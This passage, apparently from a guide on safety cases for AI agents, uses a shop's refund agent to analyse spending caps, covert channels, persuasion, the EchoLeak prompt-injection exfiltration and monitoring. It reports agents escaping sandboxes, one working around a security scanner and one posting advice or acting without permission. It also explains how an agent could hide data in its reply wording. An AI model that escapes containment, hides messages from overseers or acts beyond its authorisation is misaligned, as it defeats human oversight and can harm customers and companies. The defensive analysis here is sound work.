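Other designs do keep a total. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates*, from a small open-source project, describes software that records each task's spending in a single ledger and refuses any payment that would take the task over its cap. The payment company Dakota lets its customers cap what an agent pays to each recipient. It also requires an overall cap before anyone adds a recipient, because each new recipient would otherwise raise the total the agent could spend. The same rule would have suited Citigroup's 349 stocks. Dakota also counts payments that an agent has scheduled but not yet sent, for much the same reason that the SEC counts orders when brokers enter them.

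A simpler option is a *single-use card*, a card number that works for one purchase up to a set amount. It limits the loss from a dishonest merchant or a mistaken order without any new protocol. If the agent can issue itself another card whenever it needs one, the limit on each card doesn't bound total spending.

Agents' owners can also cap how long the model runs, how many tool calls it makes, or how many *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write, it uses. These caps control the bill for running the model but may hardly limit what the agent does with its tools. If a refund request takes 50 tokens, an allowance of 100,000 output tokens is enough for 2,000 refunds, or £200,000 at £100 each. A cap of 40 refund calls would limit the total to £4,000, but only because the payment system also limits each refund to £100. Dakota says of its own caps that a limit on the number of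 payments doesn't limit how much money they move.

### When the bound fails

The formula needs a maximum harm for one action, but some actions have no useful maximum. One call destroyed PocketOS's database, so a limit of one deletion a day would have made no difference. A limit of 40 replies an hour restricts how many people the refund agent can write to, but a single reply could commit the shop to a contract or reveal fifty addresses.

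The formula also assumes that somebody counts all the agents together. The three copies can pay out £6,000 because each has a separate cap. If the harness starts new copies when the mailbox is busy, a stranger can raise the total by sending more e-mail, and twenty copies could pay out £40,000. The shop can prevent this by having the payment system keep one count for all of them. Where that isn't possible, it can divide the cap into fixed shares, as the SEC allows. Three copies would get £666 each, and none could use another's unspent share, so some refunds would wait even when there was money left.

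The payment system must also count refunds early enough. Because refunds are delayed overnight, it could count each one either when it accepts the request or when it sends the money. If it waits until it sends the money, the agent can queue £32,000 of refunds overnight while the day's total stays at zero. Whether the cap still works then depends on a second check at ten o'clock. If that check reads the total only once before releasing the whole queue, the shop loses all £32,000 and can't recall money that customers have already received.

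Finally, a cap limits only what it measures, which is usually the owner's money. Both trading errors also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some people got worse prices than they would have otherwise. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of Citigroup's first sales. The refund agent could also seriously harm a customer without costing the shop any money that day, for example by sending her address to a violent former partner.

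| Harm | What the shop can cap | What the cap bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refunds | Pounds per day, across all copies | The shop's direct loss each day |
| A runaway bill for the model | Tokens or money per day | The bill |
| Leaked customer details | Orders looked up per hour | The number of customers affected, but not the harm to each |
| Unwanted replies | Messages per hour | The number of messages, but not what they lead to |
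| A deleted database | Deletions per day | Nothing useful, because one is enough |
| A promise the shop can't keep | Messages per hour | Nothing useful, because one is enough |

The limit on lookups is worth having even though it bounds only part of the harm. At 40 orders an hour, eight hours of lookups could expose at most 320 customers, even if the shop has records on 100,000. To protect those 320, the shop still needs the narrower lookup and reply tools that keep one customer's details from reaching another.

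## What can an agent do with words alone?

A cap on replies limits how many people the refund agent can write to, but not what those people do after reading a reply. To see how much harm that leaves, suppose the shop takes away every tool except the one for sending replies. The harness puts a customer's message and the matching order record into the model's input, and the model writes an answer. The model can't pay anyone, look up another order or run a command.

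The agent's answer can still lead to action. A person may follow its advice or run code it contains. The program that displays the answer may fetch an image linked in it, and another model may follow its text as an instruction. Some answers, such as working instructions for making a poison, are dangerous in themselves because readers can use them where the shop has no control. An agent limited to text has very few permissions, but its authority includes whatever its readers and their software do in response.

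### Lampson's leaking program

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. The program might save the data in a file or send it in a message. It might encode the data in the bill, which the program's owner has to see. Or it could alternate between heavy and light use of the computer while another program measured the slowdowns and decoded them. Lampson called the bill a *legitimate* channel and the slowdowns a *covert* channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information.

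An agent can hide messages in the replies it is allowed to send. If the model can end a letter with either "Kind regards" or "Best wishes", that choice can carry one *bit*, the information in a yes-or-no answer. Ten such choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough to encode most house numbers in an apology that would look ordinary to an approver. An attacker who steers the model by e-mail can specify the code in the same e-mail. The narrower reply tool, which writes only to the customer on the order, protects against this better than reading the letters does.

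Lampson's simplest remedy was to forbid a confined program from calling any other program, but he thought this impractical. A weaker rule, *masking*, lets the caller decide everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list. Limiting the leakage is easier than preventing it entirely. A restricted format for bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

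Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing legitimate channels has little downside but closing covert ones seems to slow the computer unreasonably. The shop's situation is nearly the reverse. Its replies already wait until the next working day, so it can remove most of the information their timing could carry by sending them in the order the e-mails arrived. Closing the legitimate channel would mean giving up free text, which is much of the reason for using a language model.

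Lampson also noted that a program may not do its job as advertised, and he saw no general technical solution except certifying the program. Confinement therefore doesn't protect a customer who receives a wrong or manipulative answer. The customer does at least have the wrong output as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

### Systems that only answer questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers that person's position when the program is far more intelligent than people. It calls a system that acts on the world only by answering questions an *Oracle AI*. The paper's proposed safeguards include isolating the system physically, resetting it after each question, and restricting who can talk to it and about what. Resetting prevents the system from building a relationship with its questioner over many conversations. The refund agent's harness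 does something similar by starting afresh for each e-mail.

They doubted that such measures would be enough, partly because the AI could manipulate an operator who reads its answers. They concluded that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

People mostly ask questions whose answers they don't already know, so they often can't check an answer without redoing the work. In 2012 the worry that an AI could manipulate people was largely theoretical, because no system could hold a persuasive conversation on an arbitrary subject. Experiments have since produced evidence about it.

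### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

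The 56 human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions, and they had good reasons to try hard. They voted on which proposals to argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
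|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over coached debaters was measured within the second experiment, where the AI did slightly better than the other rows imply. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

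In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

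Limiting the length of replies is worthwhile, but the slowed AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, as much as a coached champion. The experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much a word limit would do alone. Hiding customers' personal details from the model might not help much either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting studies, including one that found tailored messages significantly more persuasive and another that found them only slightly more so.

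Some of the results should reassure the shop. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, talking to strangers. An employee with a refund policy to follow may be harder to persuade than someone with a mild opinion about a government proposal.

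The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the study measures capability rather than propensity, and capability is what matters for a permission argument. Asking readers to be careful is also a weak safeguard, because the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

### An engineer who took an agent's advice

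In March 2026 an agent at Meta contributed to a security incident by answering a question. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reported that a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

The second employee followed the advice. Employees then had unauthorised access to sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, or over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but said that nobody had mishandled user data and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

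A working approval gate would have stopped the agent from posting by itself, but it might not have prevented the incident, because the engineer could have approved the answer or pasted it into the forum by hand. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Futurism's *Panic Stations*, stressed that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". That fairly describes the agent's permissions, but through its answer the agent could also cause a change that another employee was able to make.

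The spokesperson added that a footer identified the answer as automated, and that the employee's reply showed they knew this. So the employee followed the advice despite knowing its source. The bad advice was only part of the cause. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that Meta's internal review mentioned other, unspecified issues.

Limiting the *reader's* permissions could have contained the mistake. If a second employee had to confirm any change that opened sensitive data to more people, the same check would apply whether bad advice came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. The shop can protect its money in the same way by applying the payment system's rule to refunds made by its support staff too.

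### EchoLeak

Sometimes a program acts on an agent's text, so the text can have an effect even if nobody believes it. Many chat programs format the model's output before displaying it, and if the output includes a picture's web address, the program may fetch the picture. The request can carry private data in the address.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's e-mail and files. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, its answer could contain a picture address with the confidential data in it. The employee's software would then fetch the picture, sending the data out of the company without the employee clicking anything. The security company Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it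 in May, and both companies made it public in June.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies a flaw in Copilot as a failure to make output safe for the next program that handles it. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the entry records no known attacks that used it. Someone who argued that Copilot was safe because it only answered questions would have missed the flaw, since the program displaying the answers had its own network connection.

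Microsoft had filters against both injected instructions and outside links, and the attack got past them. Amazon dealt with a related leak in its business assistant by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Removing links is easier to defend in a safety case than filtering them, because nobody has to predict every form a harmful link might take. Similar flaws have continued to appear. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a later one in the same Microsoft product, though the victim had to click a link first.

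### What a yes-or-no answer can leak

The tightest limit on text is to allow only "yes" or "no". If an agent gives *n* answers and each must be one of *k* possibilities, then

information passed on ≤ *n* × log₂ *k* bits

A yes-or-no answer has two possible values (*k* = 2), so it reveals at most one bit. Picking out one customer from 100,000 takes 17 answers, because 2¹⁷ is about 131,000. Working out a sixteen-digit card number takes 54 answers. An attacker who can ask unlimited questions will eventually get the number, so the bound is useful only if the number of questions each person can ask is limited.

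The harness must also control when the answer arrives. If an answer can come in any of 60 distinguishable minutes, *k* is 120 and each answer can carry almost 7 bits. If the agent can choose not to reply, silence counts as another possibility.

This bound says nothing about the harm a wrong answer can do. Suppose a customer asks whether her electric heater is on the recall list, and the agent wrongly answers "no". The answer passes on one bit, and her house may burn down. What matters is how she acts on each answer:

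harm ≤ max(harm if she acts on "yes", harm if she acts on "no")

The shop can still use this in a permission argument if either answer would be acceptable. If "yes" sends an e-mail to the returns team and "no" sends it to general enquiries, the worst the model can cause is a delay. The heater question doesn't meet this condition, so the shop should have ordinary code compare the model number with the recall list.

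A series of questions can also lead to a dangerous instruction even if no single question looks dangerous. A fault-finding guide with 20 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths, and the shop would have to check every instruction the guide could end with.

### Limiting the refund agent's replies

The shop can apply the same idea to its letters. Suppose staff write six of them, such as "we have refunded your order" and "please send us a photograph". The model chooses one, and ordinary code fills in the customer's name and the amount from the shop's records. The code sends the refund letter only if the payment system shows a refund. This is close to Lampson's masking, because the shop determines everything in the channel except which letter goes out. That choice carries at most log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6.

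Without free text, the agent can't answer a customer who asks whether a replacement lid fits an older kettle. Either an employee has to answer that e-mail, or the shop has to allow free text and accept a weaker argument that the agent is safe.

| Claim about a reply | What it rests on with free text | What it rests on with six letters |
|---|---|---|
| It goes only to the customer on the order | Ordinary software | Ordinary software |
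| It contains no harmful link | A filter | Staff who wrote the letters |
| It tells the truth about the refund | The model's behaviour | Ordinary software |
| It promises nothing the shop won't honour | The model's behaviour and a filter | Staff who wrote the letters |
| It contains no dangerous instructions | The model's behaviour and a filter | Staff who wrote the letters |
| It suits this customer's problem | The model's behaviour | The model's behaviour |
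| No employee is misled by it | The reader | The reader |

Sending the model's text without formatting doesn't fully prevent links, because many e-mail programs turn web addresses into links. A filter can look for addresses, but it may miss one that the model has spelled out in words, and a customer can still type that in.

Lampson's *transitivity* rule is more useful for agents that write code. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second must be confined too. Code that an agent writes should therefore run under the agent's limits, even when an engineer copies it and runs it by hand. The rule also applies to a second agent that reads the first agent's text.

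Once the refund agent is limited to the six letters, it can communicate only by choosing which one to send. It could still tell a customer that the shop has refused her genuine £180 claim, and she might give up. A phone number for the returns team on every letter would give her a way to object, but the shop would have to test the model's behaviour to find out how often it makes this mistake.

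## How much weight can a safety case put on permissions?

Even an agent limited to six letters may send the wrong one, so the shop still has to rely partly on the model's behaviour. People disagree about how much a safety case should rely on behaviour and how much on limits. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, rely almost entirely on limits. They argue that training can't make an agent's actions safe, so a mechanism outside the model has to. OpenAI has moved the other way since its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and now argues that limits need to be combined with alignment and monitoring.

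### Li and Zhao's case against training

Li and Zhao start from a difference between harmful text and harmful actions. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever requests them, so a model can learn from labelled examples to recognise such text and refuse to write it. The harm in deleting a customer's account depends on what the user was entitled to ask for. Let auth(*a*) be the authority that an action *a* uses, and let *A* be the authority the user granted. The action stays within bounds only if

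auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*

The command `delete_user(7731)` is the same text whether or not this condition holds, and whether the user wanted the deletion or the agent was following instructions from a web page. Li and Zhao conclude that nobody can train this kind of safety into a model, because the model never receives the information needed to tell a safe action from an unsafe one.

They also object to how developers usually score agents, which is by counting how often a model refuses attacks and goes along with harmless requests. Suppose two agents both complete a harmless task, one with a tool that opens a single folder and the other with a tool that opens the whole account. Both get full marks, although the second used far more authority than it needed.

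Their figures come from three studies:

| What they tested | What they found |
|---|---|
| Models trained to resist prompt injection, on single prompts | One word associated with attacks raised wrongful refusals by up to 50% |
| Agents built on such models, on harmless tasks | 47% to 77% failed at the first step, against 3% for the original model |
| The same kind of agents, on longer runs | Timeouts rose from 13% to as much as 99% |
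| Leading models without this training | Under 15% of requests got least-privilege behaviour from start to finish |

In one example, the agent reads a planted request to demonstrate the account-deletion feature by removing a user. The original model refuses, but the model trained to resist injection deletes the account. Attacks like this succeeded against the trained model 78% of the time because they lacked the words it had learned to associate with danger.

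Li and Zhao wrote all three studies, two of them with colleagues, so a flaw in their testing method could affect every row of the table. One of their explanations is useful whatever the exact rates are. Narrow tools tend to require more arguments, such as a folder or an account, while broad tools work with few or none. As a result, the easiest call for a model to write is often the one that uses the most authority. A designer can reverse this by making the narrow tool the easiest to call.

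### Does "absent from the input" mean "impossible to learn"?

The weakest part of the argument is its inference that a model can't learn to judge an action because the information it needs is missing. Li and Zhao show that nobody can judge an action from the *output* alone, but a model works from its input, and the shop decides what goes into that. The harness can include an instruction that the model may refund up to £30 on order 4471 and nothing else, and it can mark which text came from a customer. A model can then learn to act on this information, though perhaps not reliably.

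They have a partial answer, because one defence they tested marked some input as untrusted and performed worse than no defence at all. They add that somebody has to identify hostile text before marking it. That is true of a hostile sentence inside an otherwise honest document, but a harness can always mark an e-mail as coming from outside without anyone inspecting its text. The failed defence is a reason to doubt this method, but it doesn't prove that every way of marking untrusted input fails.

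A model can also make a sensible guess about authority that nobody has stated. Someone who asks for a summary of their invoices probably hasn't authorised a payment. In Li and Zhao's own example, the original model had only the text to go on when it refused to delete the account, so it must have learned something useful in training.

Differences between models also suggest that training affects whether an agent stays within what the user has authorized. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. This decline would be hard to explain if training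 could not affect the behavior. The case does support a more modest claim of Li and Zhao's, that further training can make a model less safe.

The bigger difficulty is that an outside mechanism needs the same information. A payment check can compare auth(*a*) with *A* only after somebody has written *A* down. Once the shop has written "up to £30 on order 4471", it can put that in the prompt as well as in the check. If the task was "sort out my inbox" and nobody can say what the user authorised, the check has nothing to enforce. Li and Zhao list this as their first open problem.

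So the case for enforcement outside the model rests on reliability rather than on who has the information. Ordinary software compares two numbers the same way even when an attacker has written the e-mail, but a model's trained habit may not hold. This supports the conclusion that training can't establish a claim about every possible output, and a permission argument needs only that conclusion.

It doesn't support Li and Zhao's further suggestion that developers might *remove* defences from the model once the check is in place. A check that enforces a refund limit doesn't prevent an undeserved refund within that limit or a misleading reply. Their own definition of a safe action has three parts: it does what the user intended, it stays within the granted authority, and no attacker controls it. A permission limit secures only the second. They may well be right that some defences do more harm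 than good, but that is a reason to test each one.

### Propensity and capability

A permission argument can be made without knowing what the model tends to do, because it already assumes the worst output the model could write. But it also assumes that this output can't defeat the enforcement, and that assumption is riskier for more capable models.

If a claim about every possible output is true, it holds for every model, however capable. But the shop is never quite sure that the claim is true, because its short proof, code review and list of failed attacks may all have missed a flaw. A flaw would make the claim false from the start, but the shop would lose no money until somebody found the input that exploits it, which a weak model is very unlikely to do.

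Suppose the payment check has an undiscovered flaw, and the model looks for it while handling each of the shop's 1,000 messages a day. If each attempt has one chance in a million of success, the chance that the model finds the flaw within a year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 31%

A model a hundred times better at finding flaws would take about ten days on average, even with the payment check and the agent's permissions unchanged.

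In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. It responded by requiring its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and it kept many training and testing jobs paused until engineers had moved them to stronger environments. OpenAI had run earlier models under weaker controls, so a rise in capability was enough to make it replace those controls.

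Stronger limits then failed too, when a research model in training got past its network isolation on 20 September and gained limited internet access. It used a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Unlike the models in Anthropic's incidents, which had an open connection, this model got through a barrier that was in place.

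How much the model's skill matters depends on what it can access. The refund tool accepts an order number and an amount, and it is hard, though not impossible, to attack a payment company's server with only those two inputs. An agent that can run Python can probe every program its account can reach. A narrow tool therefore limits what the agent can do today and makes the safety case less likely to go out of date when a better model arrives.

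The tests also have to keep up with the models, because last year's model failing to carry out an attack is poor evidence that this year's would fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their environment and contact agents they should be isolated from. The shop could do something similar on a small scale by having a strong model try to get past a copy of its payment check.

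### OpenAI's argument for several layers

In the same November text, OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI relies on sandboxes and monitoring most heavily during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. As a model gets wider access in real use, alignment and controls on the whole system become more important. This fits the refund agent fairly well. An agent with no access to anything hardly needs to behave well, but the shop can't take away the refund agent's ability to write to customers, so that part of the safety case has to depend more on the model's behaviour.

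Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The evidence is meant to cover alignment, containment and monitoring together. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of finished models, inside the company or outside it. They show how OpenAI thinks about evidence, but they aren't a standard that a business using an agent could follow.

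Monitoring is useful mainly because it can catch what the limits missed. After the July break-in, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An incident is easier to detect when the designers have already studied it, so the September case is better evidence. In that case, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

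Monitoring that takes fifteen minutes is quick for an attack that lasts a day and a half, but far too slow to stop a single destructive call like the one at PocketOS. Monitoring can therefore support a claim only about harms that people still have time to stop.

Monitoring can also cover whole sequences of actions that nobody knows how to write a rule for. The shop's payment system handles one kind of sequence by keeping a running total, but few tasks have a number that can be tracked this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways OpenAI's pre-release tests hadn't caught. In one case the model worked around a security scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI observes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The company suspended access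 to the model, then restored it with monitoring of whole runs.

### How confidence combines

The shop's argument about refunds has five premises, and it needs all of them. If the shop is 99% confident in each, and they are independent, its confidence that all five hold is

0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

If twenty shops made similar arguments on equally good grounds, we would expect about one to be relying on a false premise. To reach 99% confidence overall, the shop would need about 99.8% confidence in each premise, which is hard to achieve for a premise like "nobody has left a spare credential on this machine".

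Whether the premises are independent makes little difference to this sum. The shop's confidence would range from 1 − 5 × 0.01, or 95%, if the premises never failed together, to 99% if they always did. Any figure in this range is a minimum, because refunds may stay within the limits even when a premise is false.

Layers of protection help much more when they fail independently, as the Therac-25 showed. Suppose an excessive refund happens only if the model attempts one and the refund limit fails in the same session. If each happens in one session in 1,000 and the two are unrelated, an excessive refund happens in one session in a million, or about once every two years and nine months at 1,000 sessions a day. But if the model attempts one whenever the limit fails, it happens in one session in 1,000, or about once a day.

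The two failures are likely to be related. An attacker who discovers that the cap has stopped working will send the malicious e-mail that day. A capable model may notice a missing check or look for one, as OpenAI's model did with the scanner. An engineer investigating a complaint may switch off the cap and try a new prompt on the same afternoon.

Greater capability can make permissions and monitoring fail together, because a model that is better at getting past limits may also be harder to monitor. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, which is why the company wants the first threshold in a proposed industry standard to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. Two safeguards that look independent when a developer tests them on today's model may both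 fail on the next one.

In August OpenAI wrote that it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If closely related models build the sandbox, attack it in tests and read the monitoring alerts, a shared blind spot could weaken all of these at once. OpenAI also wrote that using models this way will let its safeguards keep pace with capability. That may be true, and people probably can't check everything themselves.

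The shop can test for one kind of link by switching off the cap in a copy of the system and seeing whether the model then attempts more bad refunds. The test wouldn't cover an attacker who waits for a real failure. Without good evidence that the failures are unrelated, the shop should claim only the lower of the two rates. The chance that both failures happen can't exceed the chance of either, so the shop can safely claim one in 1,000 but not one in a million.

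### What safety engineers object to

All of this assumes that somebody has written an honest and complete argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety assurance and law at York, doubt that AI developers are learning to do this. They criticize, among others, the papers by Buhl and Clymer and their colleagues, which did much to bring safety cases into AI.

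Feakins and colleagues mainly object that most of these safety cases begin after the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds nothing unacceptable and argues that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and testing is only one step in showing that they succeeded. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to start with the design and continue until the system is retired.

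A safety case can put more weight on permissions than on a model's test results, because a limit on permissions is a design decision. A shop that leaves the recipient field out of its refund tool removes a hazard much as an engineer would. The shop deserves less credit if it gives the agent every tool first and writes the safety case the week before launch, because it will then be under pressure to justify the system it has already built.

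They also criticise safety cases that cite evidence for a claim without arguing that the evidence supports it. One published template uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why passing those tests would show this. The shop would do the same if it wrote "the agent cannot overpay" and just attached a security consultant's report. The reader needs to know why the attacks the consultant tried cover the ways an overpayment could happen.

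Feakins and colleagues call cases that merely confirm what everyone had already decided "paper safety". OpenAI's September guidelines contain some protection against this. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives its own estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. This is also true of the shop's list of harms, and proofs about refunds won't reveal a harm that was left off it.

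### The cost of limits and the pressure to loosen them

Li and Zhao argue that outside enforcement makes agents more useful, because developers no longer need the training that made so many of Li and Zhao's test agents fail at the first step. That is plausible for agents with that problem. In other cases, limits usually have drawbacks. CaMeL, for example, completed fewer tasks than an undefended system. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research from its new security requirements, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

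These drawbacks belong in the safety case because they affect whether the limits will stay in place. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees warned senior executives about security months before the July break-in. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that models could come out on time. Ordinary users respond to inconvenience in a similar way. Many Claude Code users, for example, bypassed its permission prompts.

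A looser limit that people leave alone can therefore protect the shop better than a tight one they keep switching off. Suppose a £2,000 daily cap delays so many genuine refunds that staff suspend it one day in twenty, and the agent could pay out £32,000 on a day without a cap. The most the shop could lose per day is then, on average,

0.95 × £2,000 + 0.05 × £32,000 = £3,500

A £3,000 cap that nobody ever suspends would keep the figure at £3,000. It would also be much easier to defend in writing, because the shop wouldn't have to predict when its staff will lose patience.

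### Guidance, and when to reopen the case

Governments have begun to advise on agents' permissions. In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI that advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it. The following month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper asking for comments on how existing standards for identity and authorization should apply to agents. Such advice can help the shop choose its limits, but the shop still needs its own evidence that those limits work.

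Rules for the largest developers are more specific about when to review a safety case. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The company must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if connecting the model to something new increases the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, and in some cases to internal use where a model might get round oversight. The refund agent is well outside this category, but the same triggers for review suit it.

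| What has changed | Why the old argument may fail | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces or retrains the model | A stronger model may find a flaw the old one couldn't | Attack the payment check again, using the new model |
| Someone adds a tool, a credential or another agent | There may be a new route to the money or the data | Redraw the graph of routes and repeat the inventory |
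| A supplier changes its software or permission system | Its guarantees may no longer hold | Repeat the contract tests |
| Someone publishes a flaw in software that enforces a limit | The limit may already be broken | Stop refunds until the fix is in and tested |
| Staff raise, suspend or work around a limit | The system no longer matches the analysis | Recalculate the worst case and find out why they did it |
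| The agent tries something that a limit blocks | The model or an attacker is looking for a way through | Investigate as if the attempt had succeeded |

The shop could easily overlook a change of model, because the model isn't part of its argument about refunds. Developers often replace models without the customer doing anything, so the shop should stay on one version where its contract allows, and treat each upgrade as a change to the system.

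Blocked attempts are easy to ignore because the limit worked and nobody lost anything. thezvi argues that developers should count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. A sudden run of refused refunds may be the shop's only warning that somebody has learned to manipulate the agent.

The shop also has to decide in advance what happens while the case is open. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all related training runs as soon as a new problem might invalidate the argument. According to IT之家, the company has since built a control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of the order. The control is in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each job to shut itself down. The shop can likewise put its stop switch in the payment system, where it will still work if the harness fails. After a stop, staff would handle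 refunds by hand until the tests pass.
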